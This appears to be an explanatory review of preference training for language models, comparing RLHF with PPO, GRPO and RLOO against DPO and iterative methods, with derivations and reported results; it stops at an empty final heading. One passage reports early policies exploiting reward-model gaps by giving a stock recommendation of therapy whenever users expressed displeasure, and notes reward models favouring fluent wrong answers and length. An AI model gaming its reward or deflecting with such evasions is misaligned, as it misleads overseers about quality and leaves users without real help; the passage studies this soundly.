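# RLHF, DPO and iterative offline preference training compared: what each assumes about reward models and sampling

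## Preference data, reward models and sampling

Preference training, a late stage in building a language model, adjusts how the model answers using judgements about which of two responses is better. There are three main ways to do it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second network, the reward model, to score responses, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on a fixed collection of judgements, without a reward model. Iterative methods work in rounds, in each of which the model writes new responses, a person or a program labels them, and the model trains on the labelled responses. Some authors call all three methods RLHF. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the name only for the two-stage method with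 a reward model, which is clearer.

### Fine-tuning and preference pairs

All three methods usually start from a pretrained language model that has undergone supervised fine-tuning. Pretraining teaches a model only to continue text. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with more questions, about Germany and then Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example responses until it answers the question. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe most later work adapted, used about 10,000 examples, while Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million.

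In reinforcement learning terms, the fine-tuned model is a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible response y given a prompt x. The model builds a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. Anyone with the model's weights can compute this probability for any text, including text the model did not write, and DPO depends on this. Developers keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference policy, to measure how far later training moves the model away from it.

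Training a model to imitate ideal responses has limits, because they are expensive to write and, for qualities such as tone or harmlessness, there is often no single correct response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write a perfect one. A preference pair therefore consists of two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, but the label doesn't record why. Zuma was out of date, but GPT-4's answer was also longer and more cautious, and a model trained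 on the pair could pick up any of these differences.

The labeller can be a person, a reward model, another language model acting as judge or, for mathematics, a program that checks the final answer against a known one.

### From comparisons to scores

To turn comparisons into numbers, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a labeller preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

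P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A score gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 5 gives it just over 99%, but no finite gap gives it 100%.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. Preference pairs therefore cannot determine absolute scores, as Liu and colleagues note. If a response to one prompt scores 3 and a response to another scores 1, those scores are no evidence of which response is better.

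A reward model is a network that estimates the scores. Developers commonly build one from the supervised fine-tuned model by adding a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. For each preference pair, training minimizes the loss −log P(preferred response beats the other). The loss is 0.31 when the network scores the preferred response 1 point above the other and 1.31 when it scores it 1 point below, and it keeps growing as the network favors the wrong response by a wider margin.

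The Bradley-Terry assumption is doubtful for large datasets, which must pool many raters. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) calls it unreasonable in that case. For example, if a third of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences. Standard RLHF and standard DPO both make the assumption, so the problem does not by itself favour either method.

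### The shared objective

Given a reward model, the obvious goal is a policy whose responses score highly. Pursued alone, this goal goes wrong, because the reward model is only an estimate and the policy can drift towards responses that exploit its errors. RLHF therefore maximises a difference:

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The first term is the average score, across prompts, of the responses that the policy itself produces. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference policy's. It is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gave. The number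 β (beta) sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of divergence.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with scores of 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each half the time. Its expected reward is 0.5 and its divergence is zero. A new policy that gives the better response 90% of the time has an expected reward of 0.9 and a divergence of about 0.37. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.04, so expected reward minus the penalty rises from 0.5 to 0.86. With β at 2, the penalty is 0.74 and the result falls to 0.16, which is worse than keeping the reference policy.

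*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, gives the usual reasons for the KL penalty. The penalty keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by stopping the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer. KL divergence is also used to compare methods. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares how well each method's policy performs at the same divergence.

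DPO is another way to optimize the same objective. The objective has an exact solution in theory, and Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it so that the policy's own probabilities imply a score for each response. The score is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. This implicit reward replaces r in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the policy then trains on preference pairs much as a reward model would. In their mathematical comparison of the two methods, Shi and colleagues judge both by the objective above, using the true reward.

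### How fresh the responses are

The objective averages over the policy's own responses, which change with each update (one adjustment of the weights on one batch of examples). A basic setting of any method is therefore how many updates it makes before sampling new responses from the policy.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, put a number on it. Their system holds two copies of the model, one that trains and one that writes responses, and every s updates it copies the trained weights across. The value of s gives the three regimes:

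- Offline training has an infinite s. The responses exist before training starts and do not change as the policy does.
- On-policy (or online) training has an s of 1, so each update uses responses from the current policy.
- Iterative (or semi-online) training covers everything between. Lanchantin and colleagues tried values of 5, 10 and 100.

Iterative DPO in its original form trains for many more than 100 updates before sampling new responses. In each round, as described in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026), the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model selects the best and the worst, and ordinary DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. The paper's experiments ran three rounds.

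RLHF is on-policy or nearly so. Its best-known algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), often makes several updates on one batch of responses before it samples more, and corrects for the slight mismatch between the updated policy and the one that produced the batch. Zhang and colleagues class PPO as an iterative method in which each round is a single step. Iterative and on-policy training therefore differ in degree.

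The staleness of training data depends on more than s, because a response can also wait in a queue after the model writes it. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) separates the two sources of delay. With weights copied every four updates (s = 4) and no queue, responses are 0, 1, 2 and then 3 updates old when training reaches them. With weights copied after every update (s = 1) but a lag of four batches, every response is 4 updates old, so the second set-up trains on staler data despite its smaller s.

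*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why offline data can differ from what the policy would generate. The mismatch exists from the start if another model wrote the responses, but develops gradually if the reference policy wrote them, as training moves the policy away from that reference. How much either mismatch harms the result depends on coverage, meaning how well the responses in the data represent those the trained policy may produce.

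### Where labels and responses come from

RLHF differs from DPO in both where the labels come from and where the responses come from. It uses a reward model and fresh responses, so comparing the two methods directly cannot show which of these made the difference. Arguments about RLHF and DPO often conflate these two choices, which can be made separately and give four possible combinations.

| | Fixed responses | Fresh responses from the policy |
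|---|---|---|
| **No separate reward model** | DPO: the policy trains on pairs labelled in advance | Online feedback: a person or a judge model labels new pairs during training |
| **Separate reward model** | Reward distillation: a reward model scores existing responses once, before training | RLHF: a reward model scores new responses throughout training |

A reward model can be used without sampling from the policy during training. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) use a reward model to score a fixed set of responses ahead of time. They then train the policy until the gap between its implicit rewards for two responses matches the gap between the two scores. Because the policy generates no responses during training, this method avoids the slowest part of RLHF.

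Guo and colleagues train on fresh responses without a reward model. They sample two responses from the current policy, ask a large language model which is better, and use its choice as the preference label for a DPO update. Because the choice can depend on which response comes first, they ask in both orders and average the results. A human labeller could replace the large language model, but they judged human labelling during training too expensive.

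Iterative methods belong between the two columns, and move closer to the right column as they sample more often. Their row depends on what labels the preference data. Many train a reward model first, while others use a judge model, which may be the policy itself. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) similarly places preference training on refreshed responses between offline preference training and full reinforcement learning.

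The same loss can be used with offline or online sampling. Lanchantin and colleagues run the DPO loss offline, semi-online and fully online. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) lists an offline version of reward distillation (value-based calibration) and an online version (REBEL) that use the same squared loss. "DPO" without qualification normally means the DPO loss with fixed data.

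Some experiments change one of the table's two choices, and others change both. In their instruction-following runs, Lanchantin and colleagues use the same ready-made reward model to rank responses for offline, semi-online and online DPO, so only the column changes. Their "offline DPO" strictly belongs in the bottom row. Guo and colleagues compare DPO on human labels collected in advance with DPO on fresh responses labelled by a judge model. This changes both the responses and the labeller, so the result cannot be attributed to fresh sampling alone.

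RLHF usually trains its reward model on the same preference pairs that DPO would use to train the policy, so neither method has more human data. Tang and colleagues stress that this differs from other reinforcement learning. A program that learns a game by playing it receives true scores from the game, which gives it an obvious advantage over one that studies old records. A policy in RLHF receives only estimated scores from a reward model trained on the preference pairs that DPO already has.

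In their experiments, Swamy and colleagues start their reward models from the same fine-tuned model as DPO, add one linear layer, and train them on the same preference pairs. They then apply the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory under which processing data cannot add information about its source. A reward model can lose some of the information the pairs hold about human preferences but cannot add to it, and responses sampled from the policy add none either. By this reasoning, RLHF has no informational advantage over DPO. But the theorem does not address how easily a network can learn from a limited number of pairs, so one method could still do better in practice.

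RLHF can still use more prompts, because its second stage needs no human labels for them. By Lambert's figures, InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 in the reinforcement learning that followed. Published comparisons also often fail to give both methods equal data. Zhang and colleagues separate studies in which both methods start from the same dataset from those in which the reward model was trained on a large outside collection of preferences. In the second kind, the iterative method should be expected to do better because it has benefited from more labels. A strong judge model creates the same problem, because it has knowledge from its own training that the preference pairs do not contain.

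## RLHF with a reward model and on-policy sampling

The main argument for RLHF is that a reward model extends limited human judgement to responses that people haven't compared. People compare some responses, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. It can then score any number of new responses, including responses to prompts that nobody has labelled. Researchers made this argument about robots and video games before they applied it to language models.

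### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach agents behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula, such as a simulated robot's backflip. An agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than a person could watch and grade. The researchers therefore showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips and trained a reward model on their choices, while the agent trained on the reward model's scores. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience. In eight robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The backflip, which had no reward formula, took 900 comparisons and less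 than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues collected new comparisons throughout training. When they used only comparisons from the start, the reward model captured just part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same rally over and over.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to language models. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The summaries came from several versions of the model and from the people who wrote the posts. They sent labellers large batches of comparisons and retrained between batches, rather than collecting feedback continuously. Labellers preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation.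 Some of the advantage came from longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training at 6.7 billion parameters.

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to general instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked responses to 33,207 training prompts. Nearly all the prompts were in English. OpenAI's customers had submitted 80% of them, and the contractors wrote the rest. Most of the ranked responses came from supervised fine-tuned models, and some from models already trained with reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This comparison overstates the effect of reinforcement learning, because InstructGPT, unlike GPT-3, had also had supervised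 fine-tuning.

### Training the reward model on rankings

The basic reward-model loss uses one preference pair at a time, but Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank four to nine responses together, which is quicker than labelling separate pairs. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36.

These pairs overlap heavily. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses:

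loss for one prompt = −average over its pairs of log σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a score gap into a probability. Suppose a reward model scores three responses 2, 1 and 0. If the labeller ranked them in that order, the three pair losses are 0.31, 0.31 and 0.13, and their average is 0.25. If the labeller instead ranked the second response above the first, the average rises to 0.58. Averaging gives every prompt the same weight, however many responses the labeller ranked, and the network has to process each response only once.

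The loss depends only on score differences, so Ouyang and colleagues could shift the scores to make the contractors' own example responses average zero. Stiennon and colleagues did the same with the human-written summaries. A positive score then means that a response scored higher than the average human example.

### One training step

Each reinforcement learning step in InstructGPT begins when the current policy generates 512 responses to prompts from an unlabelled pool of about 31,000. The reward model then assigns one score to each complete response, given its prompt.

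Training then subtracts a KL penalty from the reward model's score. The penalty is β times the logarithm of the response's probability ratio between the policy and the reference policy. Suppose the reward model gives a response 1.5, and the policy is e^20 times as likely as the reference policy to write it. A 200-token response reaches that ratio if the policy makes each token only about 10% likelier. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, which leaves a reward of 1.1. In practice, training applies the penalty token by token and adds the score only at the last token.

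A reward of 1.1 is good for a hard prompt but may be poor for an easy one. Training therefore uses the advantage, which is how much better a response did than expected. PPO gets its expectation from another network, the critic (or value function), which predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. If the critic predicted 0.6 at the start and the response earned 1.1, the response beat the prediction by 0.5. Changes in the prediction during the response help divide the credit among its tokens. If the prediction rose from 0.6 to 1.0 during one sentence, most of the credit goes to the tokens in that sentence. The usual formula for combining these changes is generalised advantage estimation.

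Finally, the update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative ones. The critic is trained at the same time, usually to reduce the squared error of its predictions (*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, 2024). InstructGPT's training made eight updates on each batch, each using 64 responses, before sampling new ones. The run used 256,000 responses in total, or 500 batches and about eight responses per prompt.

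### Clipping, and what RLOO and GRPO leave out

By the eighth update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with a ratio: a token's probability under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. Clipping then limits how much the policy can gain by moving this ratio away from 1. With A as the advantage and InstructGPT's limit of 0.2, each token contributes:

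min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. If a token has an advantage of +1, making it 20% more likely raises its contribution from 1 to 1.2, but making it 50% more likely still gives 1.2, so there is no gain from going further on this batch. If a token has an advantage of −1, the gain stops once the policy has cut its probability by 20%.

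Taking the minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If the policy has made a bad token 50% more likely, the clipped term is −1.2 and the unclipped term is −1.5. The minimum is −1.5, so the objective still pushes the policy to undo the mistake. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, therefore describes the result as a pessimistic bound. Clipping also takes little computation. TRPO, which Christiano and colleagues used for their robots, limits each change in the policy directly, but *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this takes more computation.

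The critic is harder to justify for language models. It is another large network to train and hold in memory. Stiennon and colleagues gave it separate weights from the policy, because updates to a shared network early in training could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining. The reward model gives only one score per response, so the critic has very little evidence for estimating the value of each token. Ouyang and colleagues described the task as a bandit problem, in which the policy gives one response, receives one reward and stops.

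REINFORCE, a much older algorithm, treats the whole response as one action. It raises or lowers the probability of every token in the response in proportion to the reward minus a baseline, and it needs neither a critic nor clipping. Two popular methods get the baseline by sampling several responses to the same prompt:

- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each response with the average reward of the others.
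- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares each response with the average of the whole group. It drops the critic but keeps PPO's clipping, and it usually puts the KL penalty in the loss as a separate term.

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them 3, 2, 1 and −2. The group average is 1. Lanchantin and colleagues use a version of GRPO in which each response's advantage is its score minus this average. The original version also divides this difference by the group's standard deviation, which is 1.87 here.

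| Score | GRPO, average subtracted | GRPO, also divided by standard deviation | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.07 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.53 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | −1.60 | −4 |

The response that scored 1 does not become more likely, despite its positive score, because that score is only average for this prompt. Every RLOO value is 4/3 of the value in the first GRPO column, so with four responses the choice of baseline only scales the advantages by a constant factor. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect because it changes the relative weight of each prompt. A group whose scores barely differ gets advantages about as large as those of a group whose scores differ widely. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes only through the KL term. This happens often in mathematics, where a checker may mark every answer right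 or every answer wrong.

Without a critic, every token in a response gets the same advantage, including the tokens of a good sentence in a bad answer. Lanchantin and colleagues also note that PPO's token-by-token correction for stale responses has been proven unbiased only when each token has its own advantage, and GRPO has only one for the whole response. They therefore sampled new responses before every GRPO update, which makes the ratio exactly 1, so clipping has no effect.

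### Unlabelled prompts and new responses

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) points out that PPO can train on unlabelled prompts and on responses outside the preference data, and that the KL penalty restrains it on those responses.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a set of prompts of which nearly three quarters were ones no human had written or labelled. Their team at Anthropic took 137,000 prompts from its comparison data and added 369,000 that a language model had written after seeing about ten good human examples at a time. The policy learned about as efficiently from the model-written prompts as from the human ones.

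The reward model's advantage in the number of responses scored can be smaller than the argument suggests. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, or between 133,000 and 299,000 in total. The reward model then scored a similar number, 256,000, during reinforcement learning, but the policy wrote these as it changed. As training removes the faults common in the fine-tuned model's responses, new faults can appear that are rare in the old comparisons. A reward model can immediately give responses with these new faults lower scores if it has learned a general preference, such as one for accurate statements.

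All of this only requires the reward model to apply the information about human preferences in its training pairs to the policy's current responses, not to add to that information.

### Assumptions and objections

RLHF assumes that a single number can represent how good a response is, but people often disagree about that. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. A single score also has to combine different qualities. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa.

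Proponents can reply that much of what a reward model learns is shared across labellers and kinds of comparison. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, only slightly below the 72.4% for labellers in the training data. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons could judge both qualities well. These results are good evidence that scores don't just reflect one labeller's quirks. They provide little evidence about people with different values, because InstructGPT's labellers were hired through the same two channels and the training labellers followed the same instructions. Liu and colleagues describe newer reward models that allow for each labeller's reliability or give different people different scores, but developers still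 have to decide whose preferences the policy should follow.

The method also assumes that sampling from the policy takes little enough computation to do constantly. Liu and colleagues list repeated sampling and training a critic among PPO's main drawbacks. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) adds that training is unstable and sensitive to its settings, so developers may need many trial runs. A counterargument is that human judgement costs more than computing. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labels, even at the US minimum wage. For the largest InstructGPT model, reinforcement learning used less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. RLOO and GRPO avoid the computation needed for a critic but require several responses per prompt, so they depend more on efficient sampling.

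The method depends most on a third assumption, that the reward model correctly ranks responses unlike those it was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues found evidence for this when they trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The larger model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%).

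But a policy in training is a harder test of a reward model than a new set of articles, because training shifts the policy towards high-scoring responses, including those scored highly by mistake. Bai and colleagues compared two responses to a question about how US presidential elections work, one an admission of not knowing and the other a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. Their reward models scored the wrong explanation much higher. The reward models may have failed because researchers wrote both responses, whereas the training comparisons contained only text from models.

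Some of their early policies exploited a gap of this kind by recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. The harmlessness data came from crowdworkers who tried to provoke the model and then chose the *more* harmful of two responses. The data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful answers to sensitive questions, so a stock evasion could score near the top of the range. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

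The KL penalty is supposed to prevent such failures by keeping the policy where the scores are reliable. In a small artificial test with eight prompts and eight possible responses, Xu and colleagues found that the reward model gave high scores to some responses missing from its training data, but the penalty stopped PPO from favouring them.

In large runs the penalty has sometimes been too weak to keep the policy close to its starting point. Bai and colleagues set their coefficient at 0.001, and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. A difference of 0.1 points moves a 50% chance of being preferred to only about 52.5%. They suggest that the penalty may have been unnecessary, and presumably the limited length of training kept their policies close to the starting point. With InstructGPT, reinforcement learning lowered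 results on several public benchmarks, and raising the penalty coefficient β reduced the reward without fully restoring them. Mixing pretraining text into the updates worked better.

Another problem is that the penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. That distance is a good guide to the reward model's reliability only if the reward model was trained on responses that resemble the reference policy's. Even then, the penalty cannot correct a reward model that overrates something the reference policy often does, such as writing at length. Stiennon and colleagues found a bias towards length in their own reward model. When labellers improved a summary with edits that made it shorter, the reward model scored the edited version higher 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

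### Retraining on fresh human comparisons

Repeatedly retraining the reward model is the strongest reply to doubts about it. Bai and colleagues trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers talk to it and compare its responses, and added the new comparisons to the old. They then trained a new reward model and policy, and repeated this roughly every week for about five weeks. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, they gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

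This added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to an earlier 96,000. Of the earlier comparisons, 44,000 were between responses from the starting model. The other 52,000 used rejection sampling, in which the model writes several responses, usually 16, and a reward model picks the best. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final policy to one trained on the earlier data alone, but the final policy was also trained with more data and better settings.

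Bai and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test. They trained one policy with about 44,000 comparisons from the starting model and another with the same total, drawn equally from the starting model, rejection sampling and the weekly rounds. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data. Comparisons between better responses were thus more useful than the same number between weaker ones. The test does not isolate the value of sampling from the RLHF policy itself, since a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling. The crowdworkers had probably also improved over the project, so the later labels may have been more accurate.

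Even the final reward model, trained on all the data, was less accurate on responses from better policies. It predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time for pairs from the starting model, 70% for pairs from rejection sampling and 67% for pairs from the weekly rounds. As the policy improves, differences between its responses become harder to detect, so each new comparison is likely to be noisier.

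Meta's Llama 2 followed a similar weekly schedule, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Meta started from 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the data mixture throughout. *RLHF Deciphered* considers such repeated rounds effective but slow and expensive. The reward model was meant to reduce human labelling, but repeated rounds reduce that saving because people must keep labelling as long as the policy keeps producing outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on.

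## Direct preference optimisation on fixed preference pairs

DPO trains the policy with a loss that has almost the same form as the reward model's loss in RLHF. A short algebraic derivation justifies this loss, starting from the RLHF objective of expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy.

### Deriving the loss

Take a single prompt, and write π(y) for the policy's probability of giving response y and ref(y) for the reference policy's. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, and so is the expected reward, so the objective is one average to maximise:

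average over the policy's responses of [r(y) − β log(π(y) / ref(y))]

Dividing by −β turns this into something to minimise. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of e^(r(y)/β), everything then fits inside one logarithm:

average of log[π(y) / (ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β))]

The denominator is the reference policy reweighted by reward. Its values don't add up to 1 across all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Call their sum Z. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution:

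π\*(y) = ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z. Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π\*.

Researchers knew this solution before DPO, but could do little with it directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^1000 responses of 200 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

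r(y) = β log(π\*(y) / ref(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z, which cancels:

r(A) − r(B) = β log(π\*(A) / ref(A)) − β log(π\*(B) / ref(B))

The last step puts this difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training, π, in place of π\*:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(preferred) / ref(preferred)) − β log(π(other) / ref(other)))

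This needs only four probabilities per pair, two from the policy and two from the reference policy, and no newly generated text.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and β is 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × e^reward | Optimal probability | log(optimal / reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.784 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.173 | −0.55 |
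| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.042 | −1.55 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 1.733, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimal probabilities. The optimal policy's expected reward minus its KL penalty is 0.55. The reference policy gets 0.30, and a policy that always answers A gets only 0.31 because its penalty is 0.69.

The last column recovers the rewards from the probabilities, but each value is log Z = 0.55 below the true reward. This offset cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so the gaps match those in the original rewards. The gap between A and B is 0.45 − (−0.55) = 1, and the gap between B and C is also 1.

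At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every log ratio is zero, the predicted chance of preferring A to B is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model and A's reward is 1 higher than B's, they choose A 73% of the time. Over many such labels, the average loss is lowest when the policy's prediction is also 73%, which requires A's log ratio, multiplied by β, to be 1 higher than B's.

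### The gradient, and the reward inside the policy

Each training step on a pair moves the weights in this direction:

β × σ(r̂(other) − r̂(preferred)) × [∇ log π(preferred) − ∇ log π(other)]

Here r̂ is the implicit reward, β log(π(y) / ref(y)), and ∇ log π(y) is the change in the weights that raises the log probability of y fastest. The bracketed term raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, and the σ factor scales the update. This factor is 0.5 when the two implicit rewards are equal, 0.73 when the preferred response's reward is lower by 1, 0.27 when it is higher by 1, and below 0.01 when it is higher by 5. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly.

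Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without this weighting factor, simply raising the log probability of preferred responses and lowering that of the others. On summarisation, the resulting model produced strings of the word "when". A log probability has no lower limit, so without the weighting, training can keep lowering it for the other responses indefinitely.

DPO fits a reward to the preference pairs and stores it in the policy's probabilities. Lambert calls the belief that DPO has no reward model a common misunderstanding. Rafailov and colleagues proved that storing the reward this way loses no generality. Preference pairs don't determine the constant that can be added to all of a prompt's rewards, but that constant doesn't affect the optimal policy. Among reward functions that differ only by such constants, exactly one can be written as β log(π(y) / ref(y)), provided the reference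 policy gives every response some probability. In the table, it is the one with values 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55. The proof doesn't establish how accurately a trained policy's implicit reward ranks new responses, which is an empirical question.

Rafailov and colleagues also used the algebra to explain some of PPO's instability. The β log Z term does not affect which policy is best, but leaving it out can make policy updates very noisy, which is why RLHF needs a critic or some other baseline. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so it needs no baseline.

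### The original case for DPO

The strongest argument for DPO is that, if its assumptions hold, it reaches the same optimum as RLHF much more directly. Both methods fit Bradley-Terry rewards to the same pairs. RLHF then searches for the best policy under its reward by repeatedly sampling and scoring responses. In DPO, the policy that defines the reward is already the best policy under that reward, so supervised training on a fixed dataset is enough.

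To apply DPO, developers sample pairs of responses from the fine-tuned model, have people label them, and minimise the DPO loss. If developers use a public dataset and lack the model that wrote its responses, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using it as the reference policy, to reduce the mismatch between the reference policy and the missing model. They used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and did little tuning. But according to Lambert, the field took some months to find suitable data and settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates.

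Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2-large had to write positive continuations of film review openings. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the researchers could measure how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, which gave six labelled pairs per opening. Over 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's scores.

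In that last experiment, PPO had the same objective as DPO and better information, so it can only have lost because it failed to find the best policy. The result shows that PPO was hard to run well, but not that a policy learns more from preference pairs than from a reward model.

The second task was the Reddit summarisation that Stiennon and colleagues had used for RLHF. GPT-4 judged each method's summaries against human-written ones:

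| Summaries tested | DPO win rate | PPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, each method at temperature 0 | about 61% | 57% |
| News articles, temperature 0 | 36% | 26% |
| News articles, temperature 0.25 | 31% | 23% |

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. At high temperatures, PPO's summaries became no better than those of the untrained base model, while DPO's held up better. In direct comparisons, human judges preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time, although they agreed with one another on only 65% of these comparisons. DPO also kept its lead when tested on the news articles, a kind of text absent from training, even though PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts.

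For the third task, dialogue, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's 170,000 helpfulness and harmlessness conversations. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's preferred responses. It did about as well as generating 128 responses and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. The only PPO model they tested, a public one, did no better than the 2.8-billion-parameter model before any fine-tuning, whatever prompt or temperature they tried, so there was no real comparison with PPO.

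These results made DPO popular, but they come from comparisons with a few PPO runs on small models. In 2024, Tang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both found that online methods outperformed offline ones.

### What the equivalence assumes

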